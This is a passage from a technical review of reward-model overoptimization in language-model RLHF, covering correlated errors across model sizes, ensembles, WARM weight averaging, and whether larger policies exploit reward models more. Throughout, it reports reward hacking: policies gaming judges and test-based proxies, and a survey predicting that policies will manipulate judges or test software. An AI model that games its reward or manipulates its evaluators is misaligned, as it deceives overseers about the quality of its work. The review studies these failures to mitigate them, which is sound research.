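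The theory also shows how errors can shrink while becoming more correlated. Suppose that widening a network has the same effect as averaging five narrow ones, with s = 1 and ρ = 0.3. The common error stays at 0.30 and the individual error falls from 0.70 to 0.14, so s falls to 0.44 and ρ rises to 0.68. Averaging five of these wide networks lowers s by only 0.11, compared with 0.56 for five narrow ones. The rise in ρ is harmless here because the common error has not grown and the remaining individual error is small.

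Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that large networks do work this way, internally averaging the outputs of many partly independent components. In his main experiment, he trained ensembles of ten small image classifiers on handwritten digits and made their inner layers up to 64 times wider. As the members became wider, they disagreed less, while accuracy stayed about the same. They also disagreed less on photographs of clothing and house numbers, which were unlike the training data. Kirsch also divided one wide network into ten overlapping sub-networks and recovered much of the missing disagreement. He presents internal averaging as an unproven hypothesis that fits these results.

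Disagreement within an ensemble can shrink and still be useful. In the digit experiment, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, even though the absolute differences in uncertainty had shrunk. A variance penalty with a fixed coefficient would then weaken, but a developer could restore it by raising the coefficient. A larger coefficient won't help if disagreement no longer ranks answers by reliability, a possibility that Dern and colleagues raise. In their model, the variance among members measures how much a prediction would change with more capacity, which need not match how uncertain the prediction is.

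None of this evidence comes from reward models, and the T5 reward models showed no comparable collapse. Finetune ensembles of larger T5 models disagreed more, relative to the spread of their scores. A model scores the response it chose higher than a random sample, and part of that increase is missing from the scores of the other models in its ensemble. Under the same assumptions as before, the missing share estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the fine-tuning seed. Between 220M and 3B, it rose from 6% to 11% on TL;DR and from 8% to 11% on Helpfulness. The trends may differ because the models in Kirsch's experiment started from random initial weights, while the T5 models started from pretrained ones.

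### Convergence between language models

The evidence that larger models make more similar mistakes comes mainly from general language models answering test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 open models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and those of 71 models on another 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

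More accurate models agreed more often. In the first set, Kim and colleagues estimate agreement of about 40% for an average pair of models with different developers and architectures, and about 45% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. In the second set, the same increase in accuracy raises agreement from 60% to 74%.

Parameter count had almost no effect once accuracy was held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's log parameter count raised agreement by about 0.1 points. Enlarging reward models can still make their errors more alike, because larger models are usually more accurate, and this estimate excludes the effect of accuracy. The result suggests that models converge because they get better at the task, not because of size itself. Models of similar size also agreed more than models of very different sizes, which slightly favors mixing sizes in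 an ensemble.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they calculate how much agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. They then report

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

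which is zero for independent models and one for complete agreement. They use the probabilities that each model gives to every option, so two models that favor different wrong answers count as disagreeing. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and it was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

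Both studies measure how much the remaining errors overlap, and this overlap can rise while total shared error falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two small models both miss 30% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 42% of those. They share a mistake on 12.6% of all questions. If two larger models both miss only 15% and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, they share a mistake on 9%. An ensemble of the larger models removes a smaller fraction of their errors but leaves fewer errors overall. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose the closer ones more often.

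In the October 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Correlated errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one. Members of a reward model ensemble are usually closer in quality than these models were.

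A smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to reward modeling because its models gave scores. Twenty language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For an average pair of models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, averaging five models would remove 28% of the error variance. The true reduction is probably larger, because mistakes in the human ratings inflate the correlation.

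These studies compare separately built models, so they bear most directly on pretrain ensembles and on ensembles that mix models from several developers. They also bear indirectly on finetune ensembles, because two copies of one pretrained model probably have errors at least as similar as those of two separately built models. If the errors of separately built models converge, that would also limit the errors a finetune ensemble can remove. Convergence would also shrink the extra diversity that separate pretraining provides, leaving less reason to do it.

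Convergence also makes the gains harder to measure. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. If a judge shares the reward models' mistakes, its scores will not rise when a mitigation corrects those mistakes.

Absolute correlations from different studies are hard to compare. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the two 7B judges that differed only in training seed had much less correlated errors than the résumé raters from different companies. Models that share nearly everything should make more similar errors, so the difference probably reflects the tasks and the reference labels. A trend with size is informative only if researchers keep the task and reference labels fixed, as Eisenstein and colleagues did up to 3B.

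## Whether stronger policies exploit reward models more

Most of the experiments described so far enlarged the reward model and kept the policy fixed. Developers usually enlarge both, and a larger policy could change the gain from a mitigation even if the reward model stayed the same.

A larger policy could change the gains from mitigation in two ways. It writes better answers before any optimization, so it may gain less from optimizing against the reward model and leave less for a mitigation to add. It may also be better at finding answers that the reward model overrates, including some that a weaker policy would never produce.

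*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that stronger policies exploit reward models more. A reward model compresses many human criteria into one score, so some bad answers score as well as good ones, and a more capable policy is better at finding them. The survey also predicts that exploits will progress from padding answers to fabricating reasoning and eventually to manipulating the judge or the test software. It bases this on an argument about capability rather than an experiment that varies policy size.

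### What each account predicts

If a stronger policy only has less to gain from optimization, the whole best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), shrinks, so α and β fall in the same proportion. If it exploits the reward model more, β rises. The table illustrates this with invented values and a mitigation that cuts β by a quarter.

| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy with less to win | Stronger policy that exploits more |
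|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.4 |
| KL distance of the baseline's peak | 6.25 nats | 6.25 nats | 1.56 nats |
| Gold score at the baseline's peak | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Remedy's gain at 6.25 nats | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Remedy's gain when each run stops at its own peak | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The tuned gain halves under both accounts, so we can't tell which is right by seeing it shrink. The accounts differ in where the unmitigated curve peaks and in the gain at a fixed distance, which halves under the first account and doubles under the second.

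The last column holds only if the remedy also corrects the additional errors the stronger policy finds. An ensemble would not correct these errors if all its members shared them. In that case β would fall only from 0.4 to 0.35, the gain at 6.25 nats would stay at 0.31, and the gain at the peak would drop to 0.09. A stronger policy could therefore worsen overoptimization and make an ensemble less useful.

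### Two policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test. They optimized 1.2B and 6B parameter policies against the same 12M reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model and saw similar results. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak, most visibly under best-of-n. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, although Gao and colleagues had thought the larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which they treat as a sign of how far the policy exploits the reward model, was also almost the same.

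A smaller rise with an unchanged peak matches the "less to win" column. A remedy that cuts β by a fixed fraction would then gain less with the 6B policy at every distance. But the proxy-gold gap is similar for both policies, so a remedy that recovered a fixed fraction of that gap as gold score would gain about as much with either. Gao and colleagues didn't test an ensemble or any other reward model remedy in this comparison, so we can't tell from their curves which assumption is better.

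The result also depends on comparing policies at the same KL distance. In the reinforcement learning runs, the 6B policy had a smaller KL distance than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps. A developer who trains both policies for the same number of steps might therefore see less overoptimization in the larger one.

Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Bayesian inference. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

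$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The starting policy π₀ acts as a prior, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it. For any two answers a and b,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(b\mid x)}\;e^{\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\lambda}$$

If the reward model scores a bad answer 2 points above a good one and λ is 1, optimization multiplies the odds of the bad answer by about 7.4, regardless of the policy's size. A larger policy has a different prior, and one hypothesis is that its extra parameters only make it a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, without making it optimize harder against the reward model.

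The formula describes a policy at the optimum, which real training may not reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how far a 1.7B policy moved after they changed its reward model. Because λ was 0.005, the frequency of a feature such as headers should change at the optimum by 200 times its covariance with the change in reward. After 200 training steps, the measured multiplier was between 41 and 49 for the three main features. In longer runs, the response leveled off below the predicted optimum. The change in a policy therefore depends on how fast it learns as well as on its optimum, and size could affect that speed.

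Their study used one policy size, but their method could help test the effect of policy size directly. Early in training, a feature should become more common in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the policy's own answers to a prompt. This covariance explained 82% of the standardized change in headers, list markers and length. A developer could measure it on samples from a small and a large policy before training either, to compare their initial incentives to exploit the same reward model.

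Gao and colleagues caution that two policy sizes may be too few to show a trend, and their warning about policies able to manipulate a reward model also applies here. Later work has still relied on the result. For example, Wolf and colleagues cite it to justify using a single 410M policy in their iterated experiments.

### Sudden exploitation of hand-written rewards

Experiments outside language modeling show that more capable agents can exploit flawed rewards more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and varied the agents' parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the setting. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents grew. In four of those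 five cases, it fell abruptly at some threshold size, where the agents' behavior changed qualitatively.

In one traffic task, for example, the true objective included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents controlling a car on a ramp learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars behind. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, which raised the average, while the passengers on the ramp remained stuck.

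In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. Larger agents kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by imposing restrictions earlier, but they did so before the public could see a reason for them. In Riverraid, however, one proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, and larger agents trained on it flew better, survived longer and earned more true reward.

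A threshold of this kind would make small experiments misleading. A mitigation tested below the threshold may appear useless or slightly harmful because the agent doesn't use the exploit there, even though the same mitigation could help a lot above it. Pan and colleagues did not test this. They instead tried to detect bad policies after training by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, and each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

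Thresholds are probably more likely with hand-written rewards than with learned ones. A formula that rewards speed instead of commute time contains one mistake, and small agents may lack the skill to exploit it. A learned reward model has many mistakes of different sizes, and even a weak policy can find some of them, so overoptimization can begin early and grow smoothly.

Mitigations also work differently on hand-written and learned rewards. An ensemble of five copies of the same formula would do nothing because their scores are identical, whereas five fine-tuned reward models differ at least a little. A mistake in a hand-written reward is therefore like an error that every ensemble member shares. The traffic result is most relevant to learned rewards when labelers systematically reward the wrong thing, because a larger policy might then find a more extreme way to satisfy them.

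The agents also learned their tasks from scratch, while a language model policy starts with fluent answers and is usually trained with a KL penalty for moving away from them. But thresholds can occur with language models too. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports one in an environment where the proxy checks answers with tests. Visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. At 7B to 8B, base models from three families had hacking rates between 45% and 50%, so the behavior was not specific to one family.

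### Larger language models under a fixed judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to the usual one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 7B, 14B and 32B to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Three stronger models formed the reference panel.

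Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly satisfied by the policy, according to GPT-4o-mini, that all three reference models rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training at all three policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also found little effect of policy size, and these results extend the range of policy sizes to 32B.

The measure is a proportion, though, so it doesn't show the total number of false credits. If a 32B policy satisfies most criteria from the start, it has fewer new ones to gain, and the same proportion means fewer false credits. The judge was also a prompted language model, not a reward model trained on preferences.

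A stronger judge substantially reduced exploitation by the 7B policy. With GPT-OSS-120B in place of GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected only 15% to 21% of newly credited medical criteria, and this share showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge only with the 7B policy, so its benefit at 14B and 32B is unknown.

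Raychev and colleagues found a difference between policy sizes, but only when the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained two versions of each judge on story comparisons, one that reasoned first and one that gave its verdict immediately. With the 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of about 460 recorded steps, the 4B policy peaked around step 320, and the 8B policy peaked around step 130. With the 4B judge that gave immediate verdicts, the 8B policy was still near its best at step 450.

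The early peaks seem to fit the second account, in which a stronger policy finds a judge's weaknesses sooner. In one 4B run with the reasoning judge, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Raychev and colleagues consider faster exploitation possible but say they can't establish it from their curves. They also don't trust their KL measurements enough to compare policies at equal KL. The 8B policy might have moved as far by step 130 as the 4B policy had by step 320, in which case the early peaks would be consistent with an unchanged peak KL.

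The comparison of the two 4B judges nevertheless shows that a change to the reward can become more valuable as the policy grows. The table gives the difference in peak gold rating between policies trained with the immediate-verdict judge and those trained with the reasoning judge. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Policy size | Immediate verdict minus reasoning, peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
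|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, so overtraining one policy doesn't explain the difference at 8B. The immediate-verdict judge did better with the three larger policies despite being less accurate on fixed examples. However, the two judges differed in training method as well as format, and neither was designed to mitigate overoptimization. The intervals come only from resampling the recorded comparisons, so they leave out variation between training runs.

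Another weakness is that the gold model also gives immediate verdicts, so it may favor policies trained by judges like itself. When a different model compared outputs from the two kinds of 4B policy, it preferred the output of the policy trained with immediate verdicts in only 42 of 80 cases. With the 4B immediate-verdict judge, 94% of the 4B policy's outputs at its peak began with the same line. Stories evidently did not need to be varied to get a high gold rating, and human readers might have noticed the decline sooner.

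Raychev and colleagues fit a formula to all their runs, using the logarithms of policy size and judge size. The table gives the fitted increase in gold rating, averaged over each run's five best checkpoints.

| Fitted increase in gold Elo | Immediate-verdict judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy size doubles | 176 | 119 |
| Judge size doubles | 136 | 116 |

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation among 16 configurations, but it has six fitted coefficients, and the researchers did not test it on new configurations. The 16 come from eight combinations of policy and judge size, each run with both kinds of judge. Five of the combinations use a 4B policy and four use a 4B judge, with one using both, so no run pairs a large policy with a very small judge or the largest judge. The researchers did not repeat runs with different seeds, and they used the same gold model to choose the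 best checkpoints and to rate them. They present the coefficients as a description of these runs rather than a forecast of the effect of another doubling.

The coefficients also measure final quality rather than improvement over the starting policy. An 8B policy can finish with a higher rating just because it started with one, so the positive slope doesn't contradict the finding that larger policies have less to gain from optimization.

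### What developers report from large training runs

Developers have seen policies exploit learned rewards at far larger sizes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model of about 660B parameters, to solve reasoning problems using only rules that checked the final answer and its format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying it left out a learned reward model because such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". DeepSeek also dropped reward models that grade individual reasoning steps, partly because it considered hacking inevitable and partly because the reward models would need retraining.

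*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives some direct evidence for this concern. It describes reward hacking with DeepSeek's own helpfulness reward model, in which the reward rose while performance on complex reasoning tasks declined. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, DeepSeek still added preference-based reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of training. The survey suggests this was feasible because earlier stages had already established the model's reasoning ability.

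These reports show that overoptimization remains a practical problem with very large policies. They don't show that it gets worse with policy size, because DeepSeek published no matching runs with smaller policies and the same reward model. "Large-scale" also refers to the amount of training. A long run can move a policy of any size far from its starting point, and the reports don't separate that effect from the effect of more parameters.

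DeepSeek's choice affects how much ensembles and penalties matter for large models, because where a program can check the answer, a developer can avoid the learned reward model instead of repairing it. For helpfulness, writing quality and other matters of judgement, there is usually no such check, so it still matters how these mitigations scale.

### Policy size with a remedy on and off

Testing whether a larger policy changes a remedy's gain requires running policies of different sizes against the same reward model, each with and without the remedy. No published study appears to have done this. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, described earlier, varied both policy size and reward design, but redesigning a reward is different from adding a remedy to the same learned reward model.

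The nearest match is *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026). Its method, SignCert-PO, compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, and makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If a small change to the reward model's last layer would move an answer to the other side of the average, the method reduces that answer's influence on training, or sometimes reverses it.

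The comparison covers SignCert-PO, ordinary reinforcement learning and three earlier remedies. The variance-penalized ensemble used three smaller reward models to keep the total size similar. AdvPO estimates uncertainty from a single reward model's last layer, and BSPO adds a regularizer to reward model training. The table shows each remedy's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning in percentage points, calculated from the published win rates against human-written answers. Each cell gives the smaller model's result first.

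| | TL;DR, Pythia 1B → 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated win rate | 21.0% → 63.6% | 66.9% → 89.9% | 26.9% → 42.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 39.0 → 8.4 | −0.9 → 1.3 | 21.7 → 8.5 |
| AdvPO | 26.0 → 5.5 | −8.8 → 0.1 | 9.1 → 6.3 |
| BSPO | 19.4 → −13.6 | 11.4 → −26.8 | 4.4 → 1.5 |
| Variance-penalized ensemble | −14.9 → −25.5 | −7.3 → −8.1 | 11.4 → 4.6 |

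Ten of the twelve gains shrink as the models grow. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because SignCert-PO also closed a smaller share of the gap to a 100% win rate. That share fell from 49% with Pythia 1B to 23% with Pythia 2.8B, and from 30% to 15% on AlpacaFarm.

But the reward model grew along with the policy, because each pair used the same underlying language model. Ono and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the reward model, because they believe small proxies become inaccurate faster during optimization and therefore need more mitigation. Without mitigation, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate by 5 points with Pythia 1B and by 38 points with Pythia 2.8B, which fits that explanation better than the idea that a stronger policy has less to gain.

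Even this comparison is uncertain, because an 8B reward model judged the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the two larger ones. Most of the mitigation results at the larger sizes also come from a single seed, and the standard deviation of the unmitigated win rates across seeds was 2 to 7 points. A gain of 1.3 points at 3B therefore can't be distinguished from zero.

Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by gold win rate but measured the policy at the end of training, so part of the gain could come from avoiding a late collapse. They checked this with Pythia 1B and found that even the best point of the unmitigated run, at about 100 nats, had a lower gold score than SignCert-PO's final policy. They don't describe a similar check for the larger Pythia model, where the remaining gain is small enough for the stopping point to matter.

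Studies have therefore not tested whether mitigations help larger policies less because those policies have less to gain, or more because those policies exploit reward models better. Gao and colleagues' results for two policies offer some support for the premise that larger policies have less to gain. The early peaks under reasoning judges offer weaker support for the premise that larger policies exploit reward models better. Rerunning the 1.2B and 6B comparison with an ensemble at each size would test both explanations, if the researchers recorded gold scores at matched KL distances as well as at each run's peak.

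## Weight-averaged reward models across model sizes

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the memory of a single one and five times the computation to score each answer. Both become substantial with large models. A 27B model takes up 54 GB in a common 16-bit format, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so five of them would need 270 GB for their parameters alone. Weight averaging avoids the extra memory and computation because it leaves only one model to run.

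*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) introduced weight averaged reward models. It reported large gains on summarization, but all its averaged reward models were the same size. The evidence on larger averaged models is indirect.

### How WARM builds a reward model

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. Attach a scoring layer, trained beforehand with the rest of the network frozen. Every copy starts with this same layer.
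3. Fine-tune M copies on the same preference comparisons. The copies see the data in different orders and use slightly different learning rates and dropout rates (the share of units that training switches off at random). They can also start from different checkpoints from step 1.
4. Average each parameter across the copies, so that φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M, where φᵢ stands for all the parameters of copy i.
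5. Optimize the policy against the resulting single model.

In their main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten copies of the reward model, ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from other policies, and averaged the weights of the best M. They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward model run, which takes less compute, but accuracy improved less. Early checkpoints were too inaccurate and late ones too similar to each other.

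Averaging parameters does roughly the same thing as averaging scores when the copies are close together. Write φ̄ for the averaged parameters. For a copy near φ̄,

$$r(\phi_i)\approx r(\bar\phi)+\nabla r(\bar\phi)^{\top}(\phi_i-\bar\phi)$$

The deviations φᵢ − φ̄ sum to zero, so the average of the copies' scores is approximately r(φ̄), the score of the averaged model. The two are equal when the copies differ only in their last layer, as with the multi-head reward models described earlier.

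### Why the copies must share pretraining

Averaging weights fails for networks trained separately, because the same feature can end up in different units. Suppose two small networks both score answers by accuracy and ignore length. In the first, hidden unit 1 measures accuracy and unit 2 measures length, and the output layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. In the second, the units and their output weights are swapped. After averaging, each unit measures half accuracy and half length, and each has an output weight of 0.5. The merged network therefore rewards length as much as accuracy, although neither original network rewarded length.

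Copies of one pretrained model mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning leaves the arrangement of features largely intact. The property that WARM needs is called linear mode connectivity. For two copies and any λ between 0 and 1,

$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\text{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

If the copies are 75% and 76% accurate, for example, the model halfway between them must be at least 75.5% accurate. Ramé and colleagues confirmed the property for pairs that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. The gains in accuracy were less than one percentage point in the pairs they plotted. They note that the property fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random parameters.

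This requirement conflicts with the diversity that makes an ensemble effective. Separate pretraining usually improved the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, but a developer cannot simply average the parameters of separately pretrained models. Even with shared pretraining, training choices that make the copies more diverse can also break their connectivity, so Ramé and colleagues kept the hyperparameter differences mild.

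WARM also produces only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum across ensemble members or subtract a penalty for their disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues' Helpfulness results suggest that this limitation matters less with larger reward models. The table shows the T5-XXL score of the policy trained with a finetune ensemble, at the best KL penalty for each rule for combining the members' scores.

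| Rule for combining scores | 220M | 770M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.59 | 2.19 | 2.48 |

The penalty helped slightly at 220M and hurt slightly at 3B. Both results are single published averages for one task, so the trend is only suggestive.

### Why averaging weights can suppress memorized errors

Ramé and colleagues argue that WARM's weight averaging imitates an ensemble with less compute and also weakens features that only some of the copies learned. Their argument uses a simplified network with two layers, one that extracts features and one that weights them. Each training run learns feature j with probability pⱼ, and a run that learns the feature uses it in both layers.

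An ensemble averages its members' scores. A fraction pⱼ of the members use the feature at full strength, so its strength in the average score is pⱼ. Weight averaging instead averages each layer separately, which scales the feature by pⱼ in each of the two layers, so its strength in the final score is pⱼ².

That result is for an unlimited number of copies. With M copies, the share that learned the feature has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/M, so the expected strength is

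$$p^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

| Share of runs that learn the feature | Ensemble | WARM, M = 2 | WARM, M = 6 | WARM, unlimited M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A feature that one run in five uses to memorize wrong labels loses two-thirds of its strength when six copies are averaged, while a feature that nearly every run learns loses little. The last row shows the method's limit. If every copy rewards length, the averaged model rewards it just as much, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge. WARM therefore doesn't remove errors that all the copies share, and neither does an ensemble.

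The theory predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. Ramé and colleagues suggest that a network with L layers would give pᴸ instead of p². With 20 layers, a useful feature learned by 90% of runs would keep only 12% of its strength, which is hard to reconcile with the strong performance of averaged networks. Fine-tuned copies also start with the same features, whereas the theory assumes that each run learns its own.

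To test the idea, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and compared WARM with an ensemble of the same two reward models. WARM reproduced fewer of the swapped labels, so it had memorized less. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training examples, about equal or better on held-out examples, and better on summaries from new policies. They call the last difference large, but the differences they plot are at most about two percentage points. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the swaps were random, which favors averaging.

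### The gains on summarization

Ramé and colleagues used three sizes of Google's PaLM models on the Reddit TL;DR summarization task. The reward models were PaLM-XXS, the smallest size, and the policies trained with reinforcement learning were PaLM-XS. The much larger PaLM-L labeled the training comparisons in place of people and also compared the final summaries. A separately pretrained PaLM-XS reward model evaluated the final summaries as well.

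For best-of-n, Ramé and colleagues took up to 8 samples from a PaLM policy and up to 1,000 from a T5 policy, which correspond to 1.2 and 5.9 nats. According to the PaLM-XS judge, WARM with two copies selected better summaries than either copy alone or an ensemble of the two. Six copies did better than two, and PaLM-L preferred WARM's selections to random samples in up to 92.5% of comparisons. The ensemble was limited to two members because of the resources it required, so the results don't show whether six-copy WARM would beat a six-member ensemble.

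During reinforcement learning, the PaLM-XS judge's scores eventually collapsed for every policy, but with WARM they peaked higher and collapsed later. Averaging ten reward model copies instead of six delayed the collapse further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four additional copies, which were the least accurate, kept the peak from rising.

The best policy, trained for 3,500 steps with six-copy WARM, won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the most accurate single reward model. The step was chosen separately for each policy, so a collapse of the baseline late in training probably explains little of the gain. Policies trained with two-copy WARM also beat this baseline over a wide range of steps.

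Both runs behind the 79.4% used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.003, so the figure doesn't show the gain with each method fully tuned. Ramé and colleagues found that WARM works best with a lower coefficient than a single reward model does, which matches Eisenstein and colleagues' finding for ensembles. The most accurate single model also may not have been the strongest baseline, because the second most accurate model selected better summaries in one best-of-n test.

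A bigger concern is that PaLM-L both labeled the data and judged the summaries, so any bias in its preferences counts as quality. The 79.4% result shows that WARM followed PaLM-L's preferences more closely under optimization, but human judges might have found a smaller improvement.

Ramé and colleagues did not vary the size of the averaged reward models, so their results don't show how WARM's gains change with size. The closest evidence comes from the finetune ensembles that WARM approximates. Eisenstein and colleagues found that these ensembles improved best-of-n results more at 3B than at 220M on both preference tasks. If the approximation holds, WARM's gains should not shrink over that range either.

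### Whether larger models are easier to merge

Research on model merging covers much larger models, but it usually combines models trained for different tasks. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 at 1B, 8B, 24B and 64B parameters into specialists in eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. They then merged two to eight specialists and measured how much of each specialist's performance the merged model kept. The table shows the results of plain parameter averaging when the specialists were fine-tuned from instruction-tuned models. A value of 1 means that the merged model matched the specialists.

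| Specialists averaged | 1B | 8B | 24B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge. The 64B models did best in every row of the results table, although performance dipped at 24B with six or eight specialists. Merging eight 8B specialists built on the pretrained model preserved only 39% of their performance, compared with more than 85% for specialists built on the instruction-tuned model. WARM's copies also start from a supervised fine-tuned model, so the instruction-tuned results are more relevant here.

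These results make it less likely that linear mode connectivity breaks down in large reward models. They don't show that WARM helps more at that size, because the experiment included no reward models and no optimization against a score. Merging specialists succeeds if little of their performance is lost, but WARM's merged model has to be better than the reward models it averages. Two nearly identical reward models would merge perfectly, but the result would be no better than either one. If large models change less during fine-tuning, merging could become easier while WARM's benefit shrinks.

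*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It merged specialist models from nine domains at sizes from 0.5B to 32B, and split the merged model's loss into a floor and a remainder that shrinks as more specialists are added. With all nine merged, the loss was 42% lower at 32B than at 0.5B, mostly because the floor was lower. The remainder was small and stayed flat or fell as models grew.

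Training length can matter as much as size. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) found that merged performance peaked at an intermediate number of fine-tuning steps with T5 models of 220M, 770M and 3B, the same sizes Eisenstein and colleagues used. In its main language experiments, training for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised the individual models' accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9% but lowered the merged models' accuracy by at least 2.4 points. Ramé and colleagues had suggested that longer training might help WARM, and they selected copies by individual accuracy. If reward models behave like the models in these experiments, both longer training and this selection method could make WARM perform worse. A fair test of WARM across sizes would therefore have to tune the training length at each size.

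### WARM in 7B models and in Gemma 3

Later papers have used WARM with larger models, mainly as a baseline for their own methods. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) ran its main experiments on four models of 7B or 8B parameters, with GPT-4 as a judge. In one set of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, its method beat WARM 58% of the time, lost 15%, and tied the rest. The competing method's developers ran this test themselves, and it doesn't measure whether or how much WARM improved on a single reward model.

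*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether three improved reward models could stop a policy from amplifying a bias. All three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones, and under PPO the bias grew much faster with WARM than with the other two. The theory predicts this for an error that every copy learns.

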